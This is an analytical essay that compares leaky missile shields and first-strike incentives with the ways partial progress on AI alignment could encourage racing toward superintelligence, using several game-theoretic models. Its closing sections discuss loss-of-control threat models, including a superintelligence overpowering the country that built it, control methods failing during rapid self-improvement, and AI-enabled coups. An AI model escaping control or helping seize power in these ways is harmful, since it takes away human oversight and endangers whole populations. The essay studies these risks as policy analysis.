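Even with a first-strike advantage, meaning that *F* is smaller than *S*, a leader has reason to strike first only if they think the probability of an enemy attack exceeds the threshold on the right. In the worked example, that threshold is 34 percent when both sides have leaky shields. It falls to 17 percent if backing down would be a humiliation 0.2 times as bad as total destruction. Diplomacy that makes it easier to back down can therefore offset some of the temptation that a shield creates.

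The enemy has a threshold too, and this can prevent a first-strike advantage from causing a war. Suppose both thresholds are above 50 percent and both governments judge the danger accurately. Only one of them can strike first, so their chances of doing so cannot both be above 50 percent. At least one government will therefore see too little danger to justify attacking, and once it holds back, the other has no attack to preempt.

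Powell (2009), in *Stability and the lack of control*, states a more general result for the class of crises he modeled. A crisis among *M* nuclear superpowers is completely stable when the threshold for striking first is above (*M* − 1)/*M*. The threshold must be above one half with two powers and above two thirds with three.

In the worked example, the threshold without shields is 86 percent, which satisfies this condition with either two or three powers. The threshold with leaky shields is too low in both cases. War would not necessarily follow, because a crisis can end peacefully even when the condition is not met. Powell's result therefore supports Chapline's claim that a first-strike advantage does not by itself make war likelier. But applied to these invented numbers, the result implies that leaky shields remove a guarantee of peace.

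Real governments may also misjudge each other. Davis described beliefs that might lead frightened leaders to strike, such as that total war is inevitable and imminent, or that the enemy will almost certainly strike first. He expected leaders in a crisis to give worst cases far more weight than analysts do in peacetime.

Davis also saw grounds for optimism, because political leaders are seldom intimidated by technical military calculations and tend to care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. Pike's clever briefer might find them hard to persuade. But Davis did not think anyone could rely on this in an extreme crisis, and on balance he found the historical and psychological evidence sobering.

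Chapline had asked for an argument that leaky defenses make nuclear war more likely. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, offered one based on brinkmanship, in which each side in a crisis lets the danger of losing control grow until the other backs down. The argument does not require anyone to plan a first strike. Powell defined a state's resolve as the largest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail. A shield reduces the expected harm from a nuclear attack, so its owner can accept more risk.

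Suppose a government would lose 10 units by backing down in a dispute, 100 in a nuclear attack, and nothing by winning. It should accept up to a 10 percent risk of attack to win. If a shield cuts the expected loss from an attack to 50 units, the government should accept a risk of up to 20 percent.

Powell concluded that unless a missile shield were extremely effective, it would probably raise both the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States and the risk that nuclear weapons hit the country, even though it would stop some of them. He was writing about confrontations with small nuclear states rather than with Russia. He stressed that the result does not depend on overconfidence in the shield, because a government that knew exactly how leaky its shield was could still push harder in a crisis because it had one.

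### The dangerous middle

A leaky shield was supposed to be a step toward the complete one Reagan wanted. Even if the complete shield would be safe, the superpowers would first have to live through years with a partly effective one. The worked example shows why that might be a problem. In it, a first strike uses 10,000 warheads and leaves the victim 1,000 for retaliation.

| Share of warheads each shield stops | Damage from striking first | Damage from being struck first | Difference |
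|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 50 percent | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 80 percent | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 90 percent | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 99 percent | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Striking first saves a country the most when both shields stop about 90 percent of warheads. It saves much less when the shields are nearly perfect, because being struck first is then less destructive. A leader who thought war was certain would still prefer to strike first, but would lose much less by waiting.

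Kent and DeValk found a stable path that would avoid this dangerous middle period. If both sides kept their existing missiles and added highly survivable defenses, the United States could reach what Kent and DeValk called "assured survival" against ballistic missiles without either side ever having a great incentive to strike first.

A shield that survives a first strike can save the victim's missiles for retaliation. If it saved all of them, striking first would bring no advantage, however strong or weak the shields were.

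Shields that are easy to destroy instead favor the side that strikes first. The attacker can destroy the enemy's shield along with many of its missiles, then use its own intact shield against the missiles fired in retaliation. Davis thought that if both sides had effective but vulnerable defenses, the instability could be substantially greater than any that existed in 1989. Kent and DeValk also warned that both superpowers might keep deploying weapons that could destroy silos without doing more to protect their own missiles, which would make a stable transition less likely.

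Today's defenses probably do not meet the survivability condition. American missile defense relies heavily on sensors in orbit, and Pollack warns that a rival that feared losing its ability to retaliate might be tempted to blind them in a crisis. The same kinds of sensors also warn of nuclear attack, so the United States could mistake an attempt to blind them for the start of a first strike.

The political problems were no easier. Payne worried that the Soviet Union could deploy defenses quickly and get ahead during the transition. Hunter pointed out that the two rivals would have to phase in their shields in a more orderly way than either had ever attempted.

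### A limited shield after the Cold War

The Soviet collapse revived Pike's argument in a new form, because Russia's nuclear forces decayed while American weapons became more accurate. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, noted that Russian missile submarines had made about 60 patrols in 1990 but only about two a year since 2000, and otherwise sat in port, where they were easy targets. China had 18 missiles that could reach the United States. It stored the warheads separately and needed about two hours to fuel the missiles.

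Lieber and Press modeled a surprise American attack on Russia that aimed its most accurate weapons at the hardest targets and its fastest-arriving weapons at the forces that could react most quickly. The modeled attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. This held even if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than the model assumed, or if only 70 percent of them worked. Lieber and Press cautioned that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and that they were not predicting one.

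Lieber and Press thought both camps in the missile defense debate had misunderstood the small shield that the United States was then building in Alaska and California. Critics called it worthless because a large Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it. Some supporters said that, for the same reason, only rogue states and terrorists needed to worry about it. Lieber and Press agreed that the shield could not stop a large attack, but argued that it would be valuable after an American first strike, when so few enemy warheads would be left that even a modest defense might stop them.

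Peters finds no evidence that a country with strong defenses and a nuclear advantage is more likely to attack. For about the first 15 years of the Cold War, he writes, the United States could have carried out a highly effective first strike on the Soviet Union but chose not to. It also did not attack China in the early 1960s, while China was developing its first bomb. He thinks critics of missile defense should have to prove that such a country is more likely to attack.

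The example is evidence that an advantage can go unused, but it is weaker evidence about leaky shields, since the American advantage came mainly from better and more numerous weapons. The advantage was also one-sided, while Pike worried about two countries that each feared the other would go first. Even unused, the advantage affected American plans. Lieber and Press report that in the 1950s the United States planned to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with an immediate, massive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, its Eastern European allies and China.

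### Golden Dome and the reactions of Russia and China

Critics of Golden Dome, Trump's planned national shield, have revived the argument that such a shield could reward an American first strike. They also say it will lead Russia and China to build more missiles. Russian and Chinese officials also call American missile defense destabilizing. Peters thinks these complaints are partly for show, because both countries are building their own missile defenses.

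Stability usually means that neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. He argues that missile defense fits this definition perfectly because a shield makes an enemy's attack less likely to succeed. But this argument considers only the incentives of the country without the shield and leaves out the owner's incentive to attack, which worried Pike and Lieber and Press.

The United States now faces two major nuclear rivals, and Peters thinks Russia and China together might be able to destroy its ability to retaliate even if neither could alone. In that case, it would probably need missile defenses to protect that ability. Powell's formula also implies that a third power makes stability harder to guarantee. But a shield that protects missiles and command posts would help most, and critics of missile defense have usually objected least to that kind.

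The evidence on arms races is mixed. Lieber and Press expected some observers to see American superiority as a reason for Russia and China to build more weapons, keep them on higher alert and adopt hair-trigger policies. In his annual address in March 2018, Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. China has also been expanding its nuclear forces.

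Peters denies that the American withdrawal set off an arms race. He quotes Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary: "When we build, they build, when we stop, they build." He adds that Russia and China had been deploying more long-range missiles for years before Golden Dome, and he takes this as a sign that American restraint would not have stopped them. But the United States already had interceptors in Alaska and California during those years, so the buildup does not show what Russia and China would have done if there had been no American shield. Putin had political reasons to blame Washington for weapons he may have wanted anyway.

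In March 2026, Peters saw little evidence that Russia or China would speed up its deployments because of Golden Dome. Extra missiles would take money that Russia might prefer to spend on rebuilding its army after heavy losses in Ukraine, and that China might prefer to spend on preparing to take Taiwan. It was too early to know, however, because less than a year had passed since Trump's announcement.

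Missile defenses have affected what governments build, say and plan for. Washington and Moscow took the danger seriously enough to ban nationwide shields for thirty years, and Russia has since designed weapons to get around them. But no country has ever launched a first strike on another nuclear power, so whether leaky shields make such a war likelier remains untested.

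## The case that partial confidence in alignment rewards racing

Just as a leaky missile shield could weaken a government's fear of retaliation, partial progress on alignment could weaken its fear of losing control of AI. Suppose this fear of losing control is holding governments back from building superintelligence, and researchers then discover an alignment technique that makes loss of control less likely but still quite possible. A government may decide the remaining risk is worth taking, and its rivals may decide the same. A catastrophe could then be more likely than before the discovery, when nobody was willing to build superintelligence.

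Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Powell argues that a missile shield lets its owner push harder in a crisis, which would be an example. Formal models of technology races differ on when risk compensation outweighs the benefit of a safety improvement, largely because they give the racers different choices.

### A two-player game

Take two rivals that can each race or wait, with payoffs chosen only for illustration. Winning the race is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. If both wait, each gets 0.5 and runs no risk. Racing ends in catastrophe with probability *h*, and a catastrophe is worth −4 to both sides. If both race, *h* stays the same and each side is equally likely to win. The expected payoffs are:

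- 1 − 5*h* for racing while the rival waits
- −4*h* for waiting while the rival races
- 0.5 − 4.5*h* for each side if both race

If the rival waits, racing is better than waiting only when 1 − 5*h* is more than 0.5, that is, when *h* is below 10 percent. A side does better to race if the probability that its rival will race is above the figure in the last column of the table.

| Hazard *h* | Racing against a waiting rival | Both wait | Both race | Suspicion that justifies racing |
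|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.85 | 74% |
| 15% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 37% |
| 8% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | none needed |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.41 | none needed |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none needed |

If the hazard is 30 percent and both sides are waiting, neither wants to start racing, because its payoff would fall from 0.50 to −0.50. But if one side races, the other gets −1.20 by waiting and −0.85 by racing too. The side that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe and has given up its chance of winning. Waiting therefore makes sense only for a side that trusts its rival to wait.

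Suppose a new alignment technique cuts the hazard *h* to 8 percent. A side that races while its rival waits now gets 0.60, so both sides race, and each gets 0.14 instead of the 0.50 it had before. Neither side gains by stopping alone, because it would get −0.32 while its rival kept racing. The technique therefore raises the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 8 percent. Better techniques would lower that probability again, but it would return to 0 only when *h* did.

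An alignment technique can also make mutual waiting less stable without ending it. At a hazard of 15 percent, two sides that trust each other still wait, but either will now race if it sees at least a 37 percent chance that the other will. Leaky missile shields similarly lowered the level of suspicion needed to justify a nuclear first strike.

If both sides were already racing when the hazard was 30 percent, the same technique only helps. It cuts the probability of catastrophe from 30 to 8 percent and raises each side's payoff from −0.85 to 0.14. The argument that partial safety is dangerous therefore holds only if fear of catastrophe is restraining somebody. People who disagree about the argument may be disagreeing about whether the race has already started.

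The 10 percent threshold comes from the invented payoffs. If a catastrophe were worth −99, racing against a waiting rival would be the better choice only when *h* was below 0.5 percent. The jump in risk would be much smaller but would leave the two sides about as badly off, because the catastrophe would be so much worse. The game also assumes that both sides know *h*. A government that believed the hazard was 8 percent would race even if the true figure was 30 percent.

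### A race that nobody can sit out

Much of the later work on AI races builds on a model with no option to wait, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

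If the winning team succeeds, it gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *es* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain per unit of safety cut, *es*/μ, equals the expected loss, 1/*n*, so they settle at a safety level of μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

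Armstrong and colleagues worked out the probability of disaster for three cases. While μ is small enough that full safety is out of reach, the formulas are:

- 1 − μ/(*en*) if no team knows any team's capability
- 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if each team knows only its own
- 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if every team knows every team's

With two teams, these formulas and their counterparts for larger μ give the following results.

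| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and ignorance of capabilities is always the safest condition. A team that knows a rival is just behind it will cut safety to stay ahead. When every capability is public, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70 percent risk of disaster.

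A later model of military technology races only partly supports the finding about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that public knowledge of capabilities is usually less dangerous than private knowledge, because states may discover that they are far apart and compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

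Whether Armstrong's model supports the case against partial safety depends on what an alignment technique changes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. On that reading, a technique that makes full safety easier raises μ, which always lowers the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, doubling μ from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. That matches the two-player game when both sides are already racing.

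But a technique might make shortcuts less dangerous without reducing how much full safety slows a team down. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider this case, though their reasoning extends to it. Suppose the technique multiplies the probability of disaster at every safety level by *k*, a number below 1. Cutting safety then adds less risk, so each team cuts more. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the winner's chance of success falls to *k*μ/(*en*) as long as the teams still have precautions to cut.

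With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, the probability of disaster starts at 50 percent. A technique that removes a quarter of the danger from every shortcut raises the probability to about 63 percent. It peaks at 67 percent when the technique removes a third of the danger, because by then the teams take no precautions. Only a technique that removes more than half of the danger brings the probability below 50 percent. Partial safety can therefore increase the risk even among rivals who are already racing, if they can race more recklessly. The two-player game excludes this possibility because it gives each side only one way to race.

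### When a safer technology raises the risk

Governments deciding whether to deploy a new technology may have options besides racing and waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that choose in each period between waiting, using a weaker version of the technology that they understand well, and using the most powerful version they can build. A disaster harms both states. Each state's knowledge has some chance of improving every period, and a state that reaches the third and highest level can use the technology with no risk of disaster, which gives both a reason to be patient. But the first state to use the technology successfully wins a lasting advantage.

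They worked through an example in which one state is ahead and losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. The weaker version causes a disaster 5 percent of the time. The states' behavior depends on how dangerous the most powerful version is each time a state uses it:

- Above about 20 percent, both states can hold back while one is ahead. If the other catches up, they use only the weaker version.
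- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind still waits. But if it catches up, both states use the most powerful version.
- Below about 17 percent, both always use the most powerful version they have.

A research advance that cut this danger from 25 to 15 percent would therefore end the states' restraint and raise the overall probability of disaster. Further improvements would lower that probability, because the states would already be using the most powerful version and could not become any more reckless. Risk also jumps and then declines in the two-player game.

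Stafford and colleagues compared only the least dangerous equilibrium at each level of risk, meaning the safest pattern of behavior that neither state would want to abandon alone. The jump in risk therefore does not come from the states failing to coordinate on the best outcome available to them. The jump also depends on the other numbers in the example, such as how well the weaker version works.

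More enmity between rivals never makes the race safer, but it does make a partial safety improvement more likely to help. Bitter rivals may be willing to use the most powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer saves lives without changing their behavior. Rivals who mind losing less are more cautious to begin with, and a modest improvement is more likely to end their caution. The case against partial safety is therefore weaker if the United States and China are bitter enough rivals to race at almost any risk than if they are moderate rivals who are still held back by fear.

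The paper's practical example is autonomous weapons. Major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear that they would kill civilians or accidentally escalate a crisis. Stafford and colleagues worried that partial advances in safety could persuade governments to deploy such weapons while substantial risks remained. They suggested that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until they could greatly reduce the danger, or could focus on making a less powerful version safer to give states a reason to prefer it.

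### Low risk, high risk and the speed of safety research

Firms can also slow down without stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither controls. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Otherwise, there is no risk. A firm that races develops at full speed, while firms that pace themselves advance only as fast as safety research allows.

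In the simplest version of the model, getting ahead of safety exposes both firms to a fixed hazard rate, λ. Three other numbers matter. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, and safety research moves at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. The result depends on λ:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not.
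- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, either firm would rather race. The upper boundary is the profit growth a single firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the hazard is larger than that, the firm gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival keeps racing.

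If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A technique that cut λ from 0.9 to 0.4 would leave the firms unable to sustain a mutual slowdown, much as a fall in *h* from 30 to 8 percent does in the two-player game.

The models differ when the danger is high. In the two-player game, racing is the best response to a racing rival at any hazard below 100 percent, because waiting doesn't reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more advanced firm. If that firm slows to the pace of safety research, it removes the risk until its rival catches up. A high enough hazard can therefore stop a race that has already begun, and a technique that lowered the hazard could let it continue.

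An alignment breakthrough could have the opposite effect if it made safety research faster. If λ stays at 0.4 and *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is. The firms have less to gain from racing ahead when safety research will soon let them go nearly as fast. The equivalent change in the two-player game is to make waiting more valuable. If waiting together were worth 0.7 instead of 0.5, racing would be worthwhile only when the hazard was below 6 percent, so a technique that cut it to 8 percent would not start a race.

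Partial confidence in alignment is therefore most dangerous when it comes from techniques that make it less risky to run ahead of safety research, while techniques that help safety research keep up can make restraint easier. A real discovery might do both, and these models don't show which effect would be larger, because their numbers are examples rather than measurements. Fudenberg and Koh also counted only the firms' own losses from a disaster. Firms that cared about harm to others would find it easier to slow down.

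Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied firms that can stop developing but can never restart. In their model, the danger comes from developing new technology, and a firm that stops still earns money from what it has already built. If two firms can see each other's decisions, they stop no later than the point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit a firm would make by continuing alone.

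Suppose, using invented numbers, that each further month of development raises a firm's profits by 10 percent, whatever its rival does. The monthly hazard of a disaster starts at 0 and grows by one percentage point each month. Both firms stop after ten months, when the hazard reaches 10 percent, and by then the chance that a disaster has occurred is 39 percent. If a partial safety technique halves the hazard at every stage, the firms continue for twenty months, and the chance of a disaster rises to 63 percent.

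A monopolist with the same profits would also stop at twenty months, so rivalry does not fully explain this result. The technique makes longer development worth the risk to the firm, even if it is not worth the risk to everyone else. In the two-player game, by contrast, both racers end up worse off by their own standards.

Trust matters in *Racing to Ruin* as it does in the two-player game. Once the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other stops too. If firms think their rival is likely enough to be a "crazy type" who will never stop, they race until disaster strikes. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a similar position at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when he said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement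 would be very hard to reach.

Secrecy makes trust harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a firm sees its rival's progress only after the rival releases a model. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build a lead before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of risk, the understanding survives only if the delay in noticing is short enough, while at high levels it survives any delay. Lowering the risk may therefore make outside inspection more important. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

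### Sharing the technique

Sharing a safety technique so that nobody gains an advantage from having it first does not remove the temptation to race in the two-player game. Both sides already have the technique in that game, and they race because it has lowered the hazard for both.

Sharing the technique may not even change the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that only one side has it, that racing carries a hazard of 8 percent for that side and 30 percent for its rival, and that the danger comes from whichever side wins. The side with the technique races, and its rival waits, because waiting has a payoff of −0.32 and racing has a payoff of −0.41. The probability of catastrophe is then 8 percent. If the first side shares the technique, both race, and the probability is still 8 percent.

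Sharing the technique lowers the discoverer's payoff from 0.60 to 0.14 and raises its rival's from −0.32 to 0.14. A government that cared only about its own position would keep the technique secret, and its rival would have good reason to doubt any promise to share.

Sharing does help if the rival would have raced anyway. If the hazard were 20 percent instead of 30, the rival would race even without the technique, and the probability of catastrophe would be 14 percent. Sharing the technique would cut that to 8 percent.

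Reagan offered to share missile defense with the Soviet Union. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not share even oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or milking machines. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan would keep his word, but even an honest offer would not have answered Pike's objection, because both countries would have had leaky shields. Reagan also proposed that the two countries eliminate their ballistic missiles, which would have removed most of the danger that worried Pike. The summit ended without an agreement, largely because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on the shield to the laboratory.

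AI safety techniques should be easier to share than a missile shield. A company can publish a training method, and a rival can test it without trusting the company. But the rival still cannot be sure that the company has published its best work or will slow down.

Recent proposals for cooperation differ in whether they ask anyone to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow their work on capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Later that month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. In his model, the accord would not slow the race because each company would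 gain as much as before from going faster.

Gan compares safety research with a common limit on capability research in a scenario where three companies race and he assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If every company devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety research, the probability would fall to about 54 percent. Safety research helps this much because the companies are already racing at full speed. If they all followed the limit, the probability would fall much further, to about 4 percent.

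He also finds that sharing capability research could slow the race. If every company published its capability findings immediately, no company could get ahead, so none would have a competitive reason to hurry. In practice, companies publish late and keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. A government worried about China would find it much harder to agree to sharing capability research than to sharing safety techniques.

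Sharing technology might still help indirectly. Armstrong and colleagues list it among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity, and in their model lower enmity always reduces the risk. With two teams, μ equal to 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability of disaster from 50 percent to 0.

A government could also trade technology for restraint instead of giving it away. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, proposes a bargain in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the trailing state stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though this is also partly because the United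 States and the Soviet Union protected their allies.

Stafford and Trager argue that such a bargain can hold without a higher authority to enforce it. If the leading state simply paid its rival to stay out of the race, it could stop paying once it was too far ahead for the rival to catch up. Shared technology keeps the rival close enough to resume racing, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise. But when the prize for winning is large, the bargain may work only if the gap between the states is neither too wide nor too narrow.

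## The case for waiting: moving first does not weaken the danger

A leaky missile shield favors the side that strikes first because the strike destroys most of the missiles the shield would have had to stop. Building advanced AI first does not reduce the danger from misalignment in this way. A misaligned system is just as dangerous to a country that wins the race as to one that finishes second, and it may be more dangerous to the winner, which had less time for safety work.

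The strongest objection to comparing partial alignment with a leaky shield is that moving first does not weaken the danger from AI. An alignment technique that cuts the hazard from 30 to 8 percent does not reward going first as the shield did in the worked example. A government with such a technique may still choose to race, but only because the prize for winning then seems worth the remaining risk.

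Rushing could also cancel part of the technique's benefit. Suppose the technique cuts the hazard to 8 percent if developers spend two years applying it, but a country in a hurry can spare only one year and reduces the hazard to 15 percent. In the two-player game, racing against a waiting rival is then worth 0.25 rather than 0.60, which is less than the 0.50 each side gets if both wait. A government that understood this would keep waiting, but if it assumed the 8 percent figure also held for a rushed project, it would race and run nearly twice the risk it had agreed to.

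### What could stand for the counterattack

The comparison with missile defense might still hold if the danger that corresponds to enemy retaliation came from something other than a country's own AI. It could come from a rival's AI, or from the rival's efforts to stop the project, which could range from hacking to missile strikes. For the comparison to hold fully, moving first must weaken that danger, and partial alignment must protect against what remains.

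| Possible counterpart to retaliation | Does moving first weaken it? | Does better alignment protect against it? |
|---|---|---|
| One's own AI | No, and haste may make it worse | Yes |
| A rival's AI | Possibly, if the lead is large enough | Only indirectly, by making one's own AI a more reliable defense |
| A rival's sabotage or military response | Not before the project succeeds, and racing may provoke it | No |

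The rival's AI is the danger that comes closest to fitting the missile-shield argument. A country with a large lead might use its own AI to disrupt the rival's project or block attacks by the rival's weaker AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-directed AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Like a leaky missile shield, an imperfect system might cope with a weak opponent but fail against a strong one. But the country would have to keep control of its own AI and keep its lead, which it could lose if the rival stole the model.

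Moving first does little to reduce the danger of sabotage, because racing leaves a rival's hackers, spies and missiles intact and gives the rival a reason to use them. A finished superintelligence might eventually defeat those forces, so the rival has to act before then.

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has tried to estimate how likely this is. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he considers how China might respond to an American race to superintelligence. His list includes cyberattacks, sabotage, missile strikes, the assassination of researchers, and nuclear explosions high over the United States to wreck its electronics.

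He sees a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will attack the American effort in some way, and if it attacks, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that the standoff slows AI development by at least six months. The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States presses on anyway.

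Delaney also says China might do nothing, because it fears retaliation, because it expects to catch up, or because no single event would show that an American project had become intolerable. His numbers are personal judgments about an unprecedented situation. Still, American progress on alignment would not make any of the attacks he lists less likely to succeed.

### A catastrophe that both sides share

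Alignment also differs from a missile shield in that it benefits the rival too. When the hazard falls from 30 to 8 percent in the two-player game, the payoff of a side racing alone rises from −0.50 to 0.60, a gain of 1.10. The rival that waits has built nothing, but its payoff rises from −1.20 to −0.32, a gain of 0.88, because a catastrophe would have harmed both sides. The racer gains 0.22 more because the lower hazard also improves its chance of collecting the prize.

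A missile shield protects only its owner, and in the earlier example it helps almost only if the owner strikes first. It also makes the rival less secure, because the damage the rival can threaten in retaliation falls from 0.86 to 0.33. A country therefore has reason to fear a rival's shield, but it may have reason to welcome a rival's progress on alignment.

A country's reason to welcome progress on alignment depends on whether its rival would have raced anyway. A country that was safe while both sides waited is worse off if that progress tempts its rival to race.

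The missile comparison also fits better the more each country dreads the other's victory. In the game, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe −4. But Delaney argues that for China, a runaway American superintelligence would be no better than one that America controlled and used to dominate the world. If losing is also worth −4, the waiting rival gets −4 whatever the hazard is, so American progress on alignment doesn't help it. Alignment then benefits only the country that races, as a shield benefits only its owner.

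### *The Manhattan Trap*

People who want the United States to race usually argue that superintelligence would be too powerful to let China have first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that assumption for the sake of argument and try to show that, if it is true, racing is self-defeating. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

The argument starts from the premise that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, military power would have to jump too suddenly for other states to keep up, and the new AI would have to defeat nuclear retaliation. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could defeat retaliation, because nuclear command systems can be cut off from outside networks and an attack on the weapons themselves might still leave dozens of warheads.

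If advanced AI would not give the winner a decisive advantage, the case for an urgent race is weaker, which supports Katzke and Futerman's position. But countries could still race for smaller prizes, such as faster economic growth or better conventional weapons, and the dangers that Katzke and Futerman derive from a decisive advantage would then do less to deter them.

They also assume that governments put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that did not understand this would have no motive to race for it. But real officials may see the military advantage and overlook the danger of losing control. If so, they will race without realizing that they are risking their own survival.

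War is the earliest danger in a race between governments of this kind. A rival facing permanent inferiority might attack datacenters or chip factories, gambling that a limited attack would not lead to full nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a racing state might avoid this:

- The rival might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat it.
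- The state might keep its project secret. They think this unlikely, because a rival could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- The rival might hold back because it expected to win. That would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

According to the case for waiting, a lead large enough to give the leader time to finish its safety work is also large enough to provoke an attack. This matters when confidence in alignment is only partial, because supporters of racing often say that a comfortable lead would provide that time. A rival might instead shrink the lead by stealing the leader's research, as the Soviet Union did from the Manhattan Project.

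Even if the project survives all this, Katzke and Futerman argue, a decisive military advantage would make loss of control both more harmful and more likely. An AI that could overpower every other country's forces could also overpower those of the country that built it. To get so far ahead of all other AI systems, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, as in the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Methods of control might then stop working before anyone could replace them.

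A slower route to dominance would be easier to control but also easier for rivals to interrupt. But the argument does not show how large the risk would be. Amodei believes that careful training, testing and safeguards could make the risks of AI very small. If he is right, the case for waiting might have to rest on dangers other than loss of control.

Even an AI that obeyed its owners could destroy the political system it was built to defend. Whoever controlled it would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could stage a coup far more easily. American voters and legislators have good reason to fear this. The risk may do less to deter officials who expect to be in control, and an appeal to democracy gives China's rulers no reason to hold back.

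Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. An agreement could therefore work even if inspectors might miss some cheating.

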